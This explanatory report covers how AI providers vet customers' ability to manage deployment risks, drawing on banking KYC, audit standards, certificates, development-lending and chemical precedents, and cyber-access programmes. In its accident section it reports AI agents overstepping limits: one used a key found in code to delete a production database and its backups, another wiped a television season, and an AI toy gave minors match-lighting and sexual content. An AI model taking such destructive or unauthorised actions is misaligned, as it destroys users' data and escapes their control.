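# How AI model providers judge whether customers can manage the risks of their own deployments

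## What a provider needs to know about a customer

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell other organisations access to those models. A customer may use the model in its own work or build it into a product for somebody else. The provider (the company that developed the model) gives a powerful tool to a customer whose staff, systems and habits it may hardly know. Providers can ask who a customer is and what it wants the model for. Banks have long asked the same of people who open accounts, and the AI industry has adopted much of their procedure along with its name, "know your customer" (KYC). A provider can also ask whether the customer is willing and able to keep its own use of the model safe, a question that KYC in banking largely leaves out.

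Suppose two insurers buy the same model to read incoming claims and pay the small ones. Each will run it as an agent, which means the model uses software tools to carry out a series of actions by itself. Both insurers are registered companies with real directors, and both have told the provider the truth. The first logs every action the agent takes. Its agent can propose a payment but can't send one until a clerk approves it. The clerks are trained in how such systems fail, and under a written incident plan, a named manager can shut the agent down at any hour. The second insurer keeps no logs, and it gave its agent an administrator's password because that was the quickest way to get it working.

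Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent gets one payment in a thousand badly wrong and each insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. Before safeguards, the two deployments (a deployment is a particular use of a model, with its tools, data, permissions and users) carry the same inherent risk of about 100 bad payments a year. If the clerks at the first insurer stop nine in ten of these, the residual risk is the ten that get through. At the second insurer the residual risk is still 100, and the company may not find out about most of them. A provider that asked only for names and purposes would have rated the two insurers alike.

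### Identity, intent and capacity

To tell the insurers apart, a provider has to ask separately who the customer is, what it intends to do with the model, and whether it can keep the deployment safe. The last question is about the customer's capacity, which consists of commitment and competence. Commitment is the willingness to spend money, time and authority on managing risk. Competence is the ability to manage it, through staff, controls, procedures and experience. The second insurer may lack either. Its managers may be unwilling to pay for someone to review logs, or they may be willing but have no staff who know how to set up the logging. In a capacity assessment, the provider judges both commitment and competence relative to the risk of the deployment, since a company that is unfit to run a payments agent may still be fit to summarise its meeting notes with the same model.

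Writers on AI governance have often considered only a customer's identity and intent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, defines KYC as a way to verify "the identity and intent of clients". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes the customer's capacity to manage risk. It proposes that access to the most capable systems depend on legitimate need, the consequences of misuse, "organizational responsibility" and technical safeguards.

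To guard against deliberate misuse, a provider mainly needs to know who a customer is and what they intend. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, contrasts a genuine cybersecurity firm that uses AI to find and fix a bank's vulnerabilities with an unknown entity in North Korea that wants the same access. A provider tells the two apart by finding out who they are. Judging their competence doesn't help and can even mislead, because a disciplined criminal group is more dangerous than a sloppy one. A provider therefore has reason to give credit for competence only after it is satisfied about identity and intent.

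To judge whether a customer is likely to be negligent, a provider has to ask about its safeguards as well as its identity and intended use. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker that sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma. According to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), the consumer group PIRG had reported that the bear gave minors details of how to find and ignite matches, and that it talked at length about sexual matters when researchers prompted it. FoloToy was an identifiable company with an ordinary product. Asking about intended use would have helped, because any provider should look more closely at a toy for small children, and Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* points to policies under which such systems are unsuitable for direct use by children. But that answer would have shown only that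 the inherent risk was high. To learn whether the toy would be safe, OpenAI would have had to ask how FoloToy had filtered and tested the bear's conversation, and who at the company would deal with complaints.

Autonomous agents can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' site, names the company as the startup PocketOS and the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to Smith, the agent found an access key in the code during a routine task and used it to delete the production database and its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before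 release* describes a similar case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season. The people who deployed these agents lost their own data, so they had no apparent reason to intend the damage. The outcome depended on whether keys were left in the code, what the agent could delete without approval, and whether it could reach the backups.

Stolen credentials are harder to classify. Someone who steals a customer's access key can use the model as that customer, even though the provider's sign-up checks covered only the customer. Monitoring helps because the thief will probably use the model for something the customer never declared. But keys are easier to steal from a customer that stores them carelessly, so the theft partly reflects the customer's capacity to manage risk, which the provider could have assessed beforehand.

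### What banks ask, and what they leave out

Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), US law requires financial institutions to identify their customers and those customers' real owners, assess their risk, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

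*Avoiding a Risky Customer Conundrum* (Sparks, 2019) illustrates the procedure with a consultant in Puerto Rico who wants an account at a bank near the Great Lakes. The bank has to establish who she is. If the customer were a company, the bank would have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it or has significant control. The bank then tries to understand the nature and purpose of the account and what activity to expect, such as how often she will receive wires from abroad and for how much. For the bank, San Juan is a higher-risk location, but consulting is a lower-risk business because it involves little cash. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it, and frequent or large wires from Panama or Colombia might raise her risk rating. Banks review high-risk customers every year or more often, medium-risk ones every two to three years, and low-risk ones perhaps every three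 to five.

Much of this applies to AI providers. Just as a bank records the expected activity of an account, a provider can record what a customer says it will do and compare later use against that. Bankers' discipline about which questions to ask is also worth copying. Tracy Woodrow, who ran anti-money-laundering compliance at M&T Bank, suggests in Sparks's article that a bank should reconsider any question whose answer does not affect the customer's risk rating. The same consultant might look less risky to a bank with a large international business than to a small domestic one, because risk depends partly on what the supplier is used to and can monitor. There is no reason to expect AI providers to differ in this.

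Banks use KYC mainly to detect crime, whereas an AI provider needs to judge whether a customer can manage the risks of its deployment. The bank's file on the consultant doesn't assess how well she runs her business, and a bank that performs KYC on a chemical plant checks where the money comes from, not the condition of the valves. A provider that copied the procedure exactly would therefore fail to check how well customers manage their operations, and would approve the second insurer.

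Identity, intent and capacity also differ in how easily a provider can check them. A bank can check a company's name and owners against government registries, and Egan and Heim think AI suppliers could easily do the same. They are less hopeful about intent, because a customer's statement of planned use can be difficult to verify. No registry exists for capacity, and much of the evidence is inside the customer's own organisation, so the provider has to rely even more on what the customer chooses to tell it.

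Financial crime compliance is expensive, and bank customers can evade it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in 2022, even though it does not involve measuring safety management. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions into smaller ones. An AI customer could likewise spread a risky project over several accounts or suppliers.

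### Who can see and control what

There may be several companies between the provider and the end user, and each sees a different part of the deployment. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a chain that runs from suppliers of computing power and data, through the model's developer and the services that host it, to the companies that adapt the model and finally to users. One firm can fill several of these roles. Cloud hosts need to be classified carefully, because they may rent out chips on which others train and run models, or offer finished models to their own clients, as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure do.

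| Actor | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's training and test results; requests and outputs that pass through its own service | The model's built-in safeguards, the terms of use, rate limits, access itself |
| Cloud host | Type and number of chips, hours of use, billing details; as a chip landlord, generally not the client's code or data | The supply of computing power, or of the hosted model |
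| Customer | Its own tools, data, staff and users; only part of how the provider made the model | Instructions to the model, permissions, human review, logging, incident response |
| End user | The product as it behaves in use | What to ask of the product and what to give it access to |

Customers control all the safeguards that differed between the two insurers. A provider can train a model to refuse certain requests, but it cannot make a clerk read a payment before approving it. Customers may not understand what they have bought. Williams and colleagues cite research in which developers unintentionally weakened models' safety training by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a small dataset) with harmless, commonly used data. They add that a model's original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification others make. If that developer has released the model's weights, the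 numbers that make up the trained model, it is less likely to have any oversight of what others do with the model.

The PocketOS accident shows that decisive facts about a deployment can lie with the customer's users. Anthropic's customer was the company behind Cursor, which had built Anthropic's model into the product. PocketOS was the end user, and the stray key was in its code. Anthropic could have examined Cursor's maker closely without learning about that key. But a competent customer that builds products has to make some allowance for its users' incompetence, so Anthropic could have asked how Cursor behaves when a user is careless and whether it stops for confirmation before deleting anything.

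The number of customers limits how closely a provider can examine each one. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, one way for organisations to access and modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. No provider can send an inspector to each of them, and most probably do nothing that would justify an inspection.

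### From proposals to practice

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey of specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, carried out in April and May 2023. It covered what companies should do if they hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. One of the fifty statements was that these companies should conduct know-your-customer (KYC) screenings before they let people use powerful models. The item was optional, and 38 people answered it. Nobody disagreed with the statement, 17 agreed strongly, 16 agreed somewhat, four neither agreed nor disagreed, and one did not know.

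In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 86.8 per cent of respondents favoured KYC screening. Its mean score was 1.35 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly below the average of 1.39 for all statements. Respondents supported nearly every statement, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording helped. "KYC screening" could mean anything from a passport check to a week of interviews. One respondent thought the survey should have included limiting access to "approved and vetted applications". This suggestion is perhaps more informative, because it would require providers to examine the deployment as well as the person behind it.

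In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to perform know-your-customer (KYC) checks on clients that rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. The threshold would start at roughly the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4, so that the rules covered only a handful of developers. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and an outline of the intended use. It would also check the client against sanctions and export-control lists and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It could monitor use through chip hours and the layout of the rented machines, without reading the client's code or data.

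This scheme took account of a client's capacity to manage risk only if the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House became mandatory. The cloud company might then seek confirmation that the client followed safe-development practices. Egan and Heim addressed the development of models but not their deployment, and neither insurer would have come to a cloud company's notice under their rules.

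In March 2025 Williams and colleagues applied the idea to model developers. They list "KYC screening / Vetting" among the duties that lawmakers could impose on a developer. The developer would vet other companies before letting them modify its model, or before permitting certain modifications, such as fine-tuning above a set amount of computation. It might have to refuse a company based in a rogue state, or one that had breached its obligations with an earlier model, though checking for past breaches would require some kind of central register. These examples again concern a company's record and location. A past breach is some evidence that a company cannot manage risks well, but a new company has no record to inspect. Williams and colleagues also distinguish accidents from malice. They suggest that passing up-to-date information along the chain may prevent accidental harm, while the risk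 of catastrophic misuse may call for extensive testing. They also worry that developers under such duties would become too restrictive and entrench their own power.

Since these proposals were made, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun vetting organisations before giving them access to restricted capabilities, though BlueDot Impact's explainer still says that no such scheme exists for AI. Other checks depend on how much a customer uses the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to perform KYC screenings "for users with high output needs". Under that plan, a small toymaker could avoid screening because its usage is low, and nobody would ask about the toy.

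Ordinary accounts have changed much less. PIRG tried the sign-up process at five providers after the Kumma affair. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than a credit card and an email address from a new developer. Only Anthropic asked what the testers would do with its models and whether they were building something for children. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

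## Indicators of commitment and competence

A provider can learn about inherent risk by asking what a customer plans to build, as Anthropic asked PIRG's testers. Commitment and competence are harder to learn about. The provider has to infer both from indicators, some of which are far easier to fake than others.

Scholars of regulation draw a similar distinction between commitment and competence. The collection *Regulatory Theory* reproduces a model by Nielsen and Parker that explains compliance partly by a firm's economic, social or moral motives and partly by its capacities. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A fine may change a firm's motives, but it won't teach staff to configure a log, and training does little if managers have decided that logs are a waste of money. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, list a "target-analytic" approach to enforcement,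 in which the regulator fits its response to the organisation it faces. A provider can fit its response to each customer in the same way.

### The four combinations

| | High competence | Low competence |
|---|---|---|
| High commitment | Access | Training and support |
| Low commitment | Pressure | Refusal |

An insurer that logs its AI agent's actions and has a clerk approve each payment shows strong commitment and competence, so the provider can give it access.

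A small medical practice might be willing but unable to manage the risks of its AI booking agent. Its manager reads every complaint and would gladly pay for safeguards, but nobody there knows how to restrict which data the agent can access. Pressure from the provider wouldn't help, because the practice already wants safeguards. In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published due diligence guidance for AI companies. It advises them to consider giving smaller customers resources and training, as specific to the customer as possible, and to look for obstacles in their own business practices. A provider is partly responsible for its customers' incompetence if its manual makes the logging settings hard to find.

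Customers that are able but unwilling to manage risks are easy to misjudge. For example, managers at a large software firm may tell its first-rate security team not to delay a launch. The firm's paperwork will still be excellent because skilled people write it. Training the team would change nothing. The provider has to give the managers a reason to prioritize safety, for instance by withholding the agent's payment tools until the logging works. Whether this succeeds will depend on the provider's leverage (its ability to change what a customer does).

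A customer that lacks both qualities should not get the deployment it asked for, though a less dangerous use may remain open to it.

The World Bank, which lends mainly to governments, treats a lack of capacity as easier to fix than a lack of commitment. Under its *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026), "the capacity and commitment of the Borrower" helps determine a project's risk class. One sign of a High Risk project is significant concern about the capacity, commitment and track record of those involved in dealing with affected people. In the next class down, Substantial Risk, the corresponding concern is only about capacity and experience, and the Bank expects that its support could address it. The Bank includes these judgements in a single risk class. A provider would do better to rate inherent risk separately, because otherwise a well-run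 but very dangerous deployment may get the same rating as a badly run harmless one.

From outside, a provider can't tell whether a customer lacks logs because it wouldn't pay for them or because it didn't know how to set them up. Offering help is a fairly easy way to find out. Most willing customers will accept the help and act on it within weeks, while an unwilling one will keep finding reasons to wait. The result is still rough, because the customer's security team may be committed while its sales department is not, and the provider will usually be talking to only one of them.

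### What to look for, and how customers could fake it

A company shows commitment mainly by what it gives up for the sake of safety, and competence by what its staff and systems do when something goes wrong.

| Indicator | What would show it | How a customer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment** | | |
| Named accountable executive | A board minute assigning the role; a conversation with that person about the deployment | Naming someone senior who has never seen the system |
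| Budget and staff | An approved budget; names and hours of the people assigned | Counting people who already have other full-time jobs |
| Authority to stop a deployment | A written delegation; a record of somebody using it | Granting the power on paper while expecting staff to ask the head of sales first |
| Disclosure of past incidents | An incident log with follow-up, compared with press and court records | Disclosing only trivial incidents, or those already public |
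| Acceptance of audit | A signed audit clause; earlier audit reports, findings included | Agreeing in principle, then narrowing the scope or stalling over dates |
| **Competence** | | |
| Risk assessment of the specific use | A document, dated before launch, that covers this agent's tools, data and users | Changing the company name on a template |
| Access controls | An export of the agent's live permissions; an attempt at a forbidden action | Showing the settings of a test system |
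| Logging | Log entries for requests that the provider picks | Preparing a sample, or switching logging on for the review |
| Human oversight of agents | Rejection rates; a trial with planted errors | Employing reviewers who approve everything |
| Tested incident response | A drill report with times and faults found; an unannounced call to the emergency number | Writing a plan that nobody has rehearsed |
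| Relevant qualifications | Confirmation from the issuing body; an interview with the people who will run the deployment | Listing a consultant who visits twice a year |

A named executive is the easiest of these indicators to supply. The OECD advises every company in the AI supply chain to give senior managers oversight of AI due diligence, give the board a wider responsibility, and document who does what. Any company can put a name on a form, so the name alone is weak evidence. The OECD also suggests including risk management in staff evaluations, which is harder to do for show because it affects what people earn. Formal authority to stop a deployment is also weak evidence, but the provider can learn a good deal by asking when somebody last used it.

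The number of incidents a customer discloses can be misleading, because a company that looks for incidents will find more of them than a company that doesn't. The insurer without logs could honestly report that it knew of none. Marking customers down for every incident they disclosed would also encourage them to disclose less, so a provider should give more weight to what the customer did afterwards. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes this approach. Written for auditors of companies that use AI services, it recommends reviewing records of leaked credentials and misuse of the company's connections to those services, and checking how the company changed its policies in response.

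The same guidelines help distinguish companies that really accept audits from those that do so only in name. Auditors should confirm that a company doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits, and that the people who run its AI systems don't control the assessment. Where the company has put off fixing a problem, they should look for a formal record showing that a named person with authority knew about the risk and accepted it.

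To judge competence, a provider can ask for working material as well as policies. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors request samples such as prompt templates, configuration scripts, code histories and the tickets that record changes to AI services. Six months of consistent change tickets would be much harder to fake than a convincing policy, which a customer could write, or have a model write, in an afternoon. The samples also show whether the customer has thought about its deployment. A serious risk assessment for FoloToy's bear would have dealt with matches and sexual conversation, since small children would talk to it alone.

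On access controls, auditors check whether each account has only the permissions its task requires ("least privilege") and whether the company regularly reviews who has access to what. They also check whether it keeps its access keys in a dedicated secrets manager rather than in code, where PocketOS left its keys.

For agents, the Cloud Security Alliance's checks cover the customer's policy, staff training, approval of new tools based on a documented risk assessment, monitoring, and vendor documentation. A customer could pass all of these and still have a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading. A provider could find out by asking the insurer to plant 50 bad payments among the real ones, while blocking them from being paid. If the clerks stopped 45, their true success rate would probably lie between about 79 and 96 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). For an insurer whose agent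 proposes 100 bad payments a year, between four and 21 would get through. That estimate is imprecise, but it easily distinguishes real review from approval without reading. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and the clerks shouldn't know which week the trial is on.

Qualifications are probably the weakest sign of competence. They show that a person once learned something general, but the provider still has to find out whether that person will have any influence over the deployment.

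### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to believe what a company says about itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules. Its *AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies. An earlier version, *Auditing Standard No. 15*, also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. These principles suggest how to rank the evidence an AI provider receives, from weakest to strongest. Suppose the insurer claims to log everything its agent does.

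1. **Self-description.** A manager says so on a call or in a questionnaire. A false answer costs almost nothing.
2. **Attestation.** An officer signs a formal statement that the logging is in place. The provider may never check it, but the signatory now risks the contract and perhaps a lawsuit.
3. **Certificate.** An outside auditor has examined the company against a standard. The company paid the auditor, though, and chose what the audit would cover.
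4. **Independent record.** An insurance regulator's inspection report describes the logs. The insurer neither hired the inspector nor set the terms.
5. **Direct test.** The provider picks ten requests from its own records and asks for the matching log entries, with the name of the clerk who approved each payment. The insurer would find this hard to fake, because the provider already holds half of the answer.

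Auditors also trust a company's internal information more when its controls over that information work, so the indicators are not independent. If the insurer that gave its agent an administrator's password started keeping logs, they would still be poor evidence because the agent might be able to alter them.

The order concerns reliability, but evidence also has to be relevant. PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained from External Sources* warns that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable. For example, the insurer's own sketch of how the payments agent works is less reliable than a certificate from a respected auditor, but much more relevant if the certificate doesn't cover the agent. The PCAOB calls for additional evidence where either quality is lacking, and requires more and better evidence as the risk rises.

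Direct tests measure competence better than commitment. A provider can test in an afternoon whether a customer's shutdown procedure works, but it takes months to see whether managers will keep paying for the night shift that operates it. An independent record of the company's past conduct is better evidence of that commitment than any test. Ranking these indicators by reliability doesn't show how well they predict safe conduct, which is an empirical question.

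### What the certificates cover

A provider with thousands of customers will be tempted to rely on certificates, because someone else has already assessed the customer. Customers are most likely to offer ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II.

| | What the auditor examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI: policies, roles, risk and impact assessments, corrective action | Whether a particular deployment is safe; AI systems outside the chosen scope |
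| ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation's system for managing information security and cyber risk | Harmful or mistaken outputs; whether people review an agent's decisions; assets outside the chosen scope |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls a company describes, for security and any further categories it selects, worked over a period of months | Controls outside the description; the model's behaviour; anything after the period ends |

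ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to a capacity assessment. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, according to *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) from BSI, the British standards body. These requirements cover much of both commitment and competence, at least on paper. *ISO 42001 Explained*, by DQS, a company that issues the certificates, describes an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. Auditors first review documents and then assess how the system works in practice, according to *ISO 42001*, a guide from the compliance firm DataGuard.

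AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard focuses on organisational practices and processes, while the EU AI Act focuses on individual AI systems. A company can therefore have a sound procedure for assessing risks and still assess one of them badly. BSI adds that the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

A certificate is most likely to mislead about its scope, because the company defines which AI systems its management system covers. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation*, by the training firm Readynez, notes that a certificate for a narrow advisory service gives no assurance about a wider range of AI products. An insurer could honestly display a certificate that covers its website chatbot but not its payments agent. Readynez also warns that some certifiers offer audits without accreditation, meaning that no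 recognised body has checked their competence. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify against 42001. A provider should at least ask for the scope statement, the name of the accrediting body, and the "Statement of Applicability", which records which of the standard's controls the company applies.

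A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of the controls at a company that provides services to others, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, whereas for a Type II report the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period. Type II is therefore better evidence about logging and access controls than most certificates. A provider should first read the list of exceptions, which describes where the accountant found that a control had failed. If a customer sends only the cover page, that is probably a warning sign, because the cover page leaves out the exceptions.

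### What the OECD asks developers to check

In its 2026 guidance, the OECD distinguishes suppliers of inputs to AI, companies involved in the life of an AI system (including developers), and users. Under Step 2.2, which covers the most significant risks, developers should identify which business relationships bear on those risks and review whether the high-risk ones have due diligence policies and internal management systems. These are the same systems the guidance recommends to everybody, and they include accountable managers, trained staff, incident monitoring and response, and contingency plans for failures. Developers can draw on audits, inspections, legal reviews, reports by trade unions and civil society, and their own know-your-customer (KYC) files.

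The OECD suggests criteria that flag potentially high-risk sales, so that only these sales need further due diligence before approval and low-risk sales can go ahead without much trouble. Developers might combine this screening with their existing checks for export controls and sanctions. They should also train the relevant staff and build responsible conduct into the performance incentives of sales teams. The incentives matter because salespeople on commission have a reason not to flag risky sales.

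If a customer causes harm, a provider that could have learned of the customer's bad record is in a weaker position than one that had nothing to find. Two versions of a hypothetical OECD case illustrate this. In the first, Company X sells worker-monitoring software to Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring staff without their consent. Company A uses the results to dismiss suspected organisers. The OECD concludes that Company X contributed to the harm, because it built the product without sufficient safeguards and because the buyer's record made harm more likely. In the second, an academic institution obtains the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own employees. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, since nothing about the customer or its stated use suggested the risk.

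The guidance is vague about how good a customer's policies have to be. The OECD provides a more detailed list of what information to gather: commitments to recognised standards, the significant risks the company has identified, its criteria for ranking them, actions taken or planned (with timelines and benchmarks where possible), measures to track results, and any part in remedying harm. The OECD wrote this list for suppliers and users who are assessing developers, so applying it to customers means adapting it.

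Most of the list also applies to customers. The insurer could name wrongly refused claims as a significant risk, report how many its clerks catch, and explain how it compensates policyholders. But a customer can't answer for risks that arise from the model's training, which only the provider knows about. The list also has nothing specific on permissions, logging or human approval, which separated the two insurers, so a provider that adopted it would have to add its own technical questions.

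### Precedents in chemicals and development lending

Chemical makers, like AI model providers, sell useful products that can be dangerous if customers handle them carelessly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *How to Improve Safe Handling of Chemical Products* (2001) describes how the Sartomer Company of Exton, Pennsylvania, assessed whether new and potential customers could handle its products safely. Sartomer first scored each product for acute and chronic health hazard, flammability, reactivity and carcinogenicity. It gave buyers of the most hazardous products, "category A", top priority for review, and lowered the priority of customers in an industry safety programme. Sales staff then reviewed each customer's environmental, health and safety practices and recommended improvements where warranted. Some customers also received training, at their own site or at Sartomer's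 headquarters.

Sartomer thus used inherent risk to decide which customers to review first. It treated membership of a safety programme, which is roughly equivalent to a certificate, as a reason to review a customer later, but not to exempt it. The use of sales staff as reviewers is more debatable, since they know the customers and visit them anyway but also want the sale. Sartomer's main difficulty was getting the whole company to take product safety seriously, so it made business managers responsible for safety and put it on the agenda of quarterly reviews with distributors. The EPA considered the scheme feasible for small businesses. Its fact sheet gives no accident figures and mentions no refused sales, so it is evidence that a supplier can run such reviews but provides little evidence that they work.

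Not all chemical suppliers look so closely either. The Chemical Industries Association's *Product Stewardship* (2019) tells British suppliers to check a new customer's legitimacy and intended use, advise on safe handling, and seek feedback on misuse. The checks on new customers cover only identity and intent. *ChemLock*, a programme of the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency (CISA), goes further. Under it, a seller's KYC policy may include refusing customers who fail preset criteria, which can include an evaluation of security at the customer's site. This evaluation tests the customer's capacity, but to prevent theft and misuse rather than accidents.

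The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies in developing countries, has the fullest procedure. Under its *Environmental and Social Review Procedures Manual* (2025), staff look for clients "willing and able" to meet the IFC's environmental and social requirements. A specialist sends the client a questionnaire, requests documents and reads public information about the client. Most direct investments also require a site visit, where the specialist inspects the facilities, interviews managers, staff and contractors, and meets people from affected communities. The specialist then judges how well the client's management system works, and the client's "capacity and willingness to manage" the risks.

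The specialist then lists the gaps and drafts an action plan with deadlines. The client must estimate what the plan will cost, and the IFC checks that the client's financial plan can cover it. This costing step may be the most useful one for an AI provider to copy. A customer can easily promise to introduce human review, but a promise that includes two salaries and a start date is some evidence of commitment, and a badly wrong estimate is some evidence that the customer lacks competence. The client must act on the highest risks before the IFC will sign the agreement, and on other important risks before the IFC releases money.

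The IFC doesn't expect a client to be fully competent at the start. Its *Policy on Environmental and Social Sustainability* (2012) limits financing to activities expected to meet the IFC's standards "within a reasonable period of time", and a client that persistently delays can lose the IFC's support. When a client misses a deadline in the action plan, the specialist first tries to learn why, and may explain the requirement again or offer technical advice. This gives a client that misunderstood the requirement a chance to show that it had been willing to comply.

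The IFC rates clients from 1 ("Excellent") to 4 ("Unsatisfactory"), and a late action plan still usually means a rating no better than 3. Specialists calculate the rating from set criteria and can override it if they explain why. The IFC treats any new investment in a client rated 3 or 4 as high-risk, and does the same for former clients for three years after they leave with such a rating. The ratings are internal to the IFC. A model provider that kept its own internal ratings would likewise not see a customer's terrible record with a rival.

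## How AI companies vet organisations for restricted capabilities

The IFC assesses every company it finances directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI look closely only at customers that want capabilities the two companies withhold from everyone else. Most of these capabilities concern computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software and write code to exploit it is as useful to a thief as to the bank's security team.

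### From chosen partners to open applications

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* puts the first group at roughly 50 partners, among them Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had hardly covered. By then the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

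A provider can consider 50 well-known partners individually, but it needs an application process with rules to admit thousands of security teams. OpenAI was already running one in the spring, called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, illustrates the programme's access levels with a single task, in which a user asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a published flaw. For ordinary users, the model refuses or offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For vetted defenders, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but refuses to attack a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for specialised work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), carries out the live attack.

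OpenAI had trained that variant mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Similarly, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can buy Fable, while Mythos is for vetted individuals and organisations. So reviewers in both companies' programmes mostly decide how far to relax the safeguards on a model the applicant could already use.

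Security teams can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic announced it would extend the programme to Mythos, and by October 6 it had replaced the single level of access with three tiers.

AI companies can also share a dangerous capability by limiting how customers interact with the model. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Its product Claude Security therefore runs Mythos 5 on a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, without letting the user prompt the model during the scan. This lowers the inherent risk, so Anthropic has less need to judge whether the customer can manage it. An administrator at a company on Anthropic's Enterprise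 plan can simply switch the product on.

### An application to Anthropic

Suppose the first insurer, the one that logs everything, employs a red team, which attacks the company's own systems and reports what it finds. The team wants Claude to write exploits, but the ordinary safeguards block this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that the insurer could apply for.

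| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing; writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
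| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login; the same rule on keys; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
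| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends to identify itself. Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, and phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware keys, won't work on a fake website.

The insurer needs Red Team Access. An owner or administrator of the Anthropic account the team will use submits the application, because approval doesn't carry over to the company's other accounts. That person supplies the insurer's legal name, address and business registration number, along with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. If the insurer buys Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, it still applies to Anthropic for vetting, and it runs a command in its cloud account to prove that it controls the account.

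Next, the insurer describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. It attests to the security controls and supplies evidence about the team. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on each document should match the applicant's.

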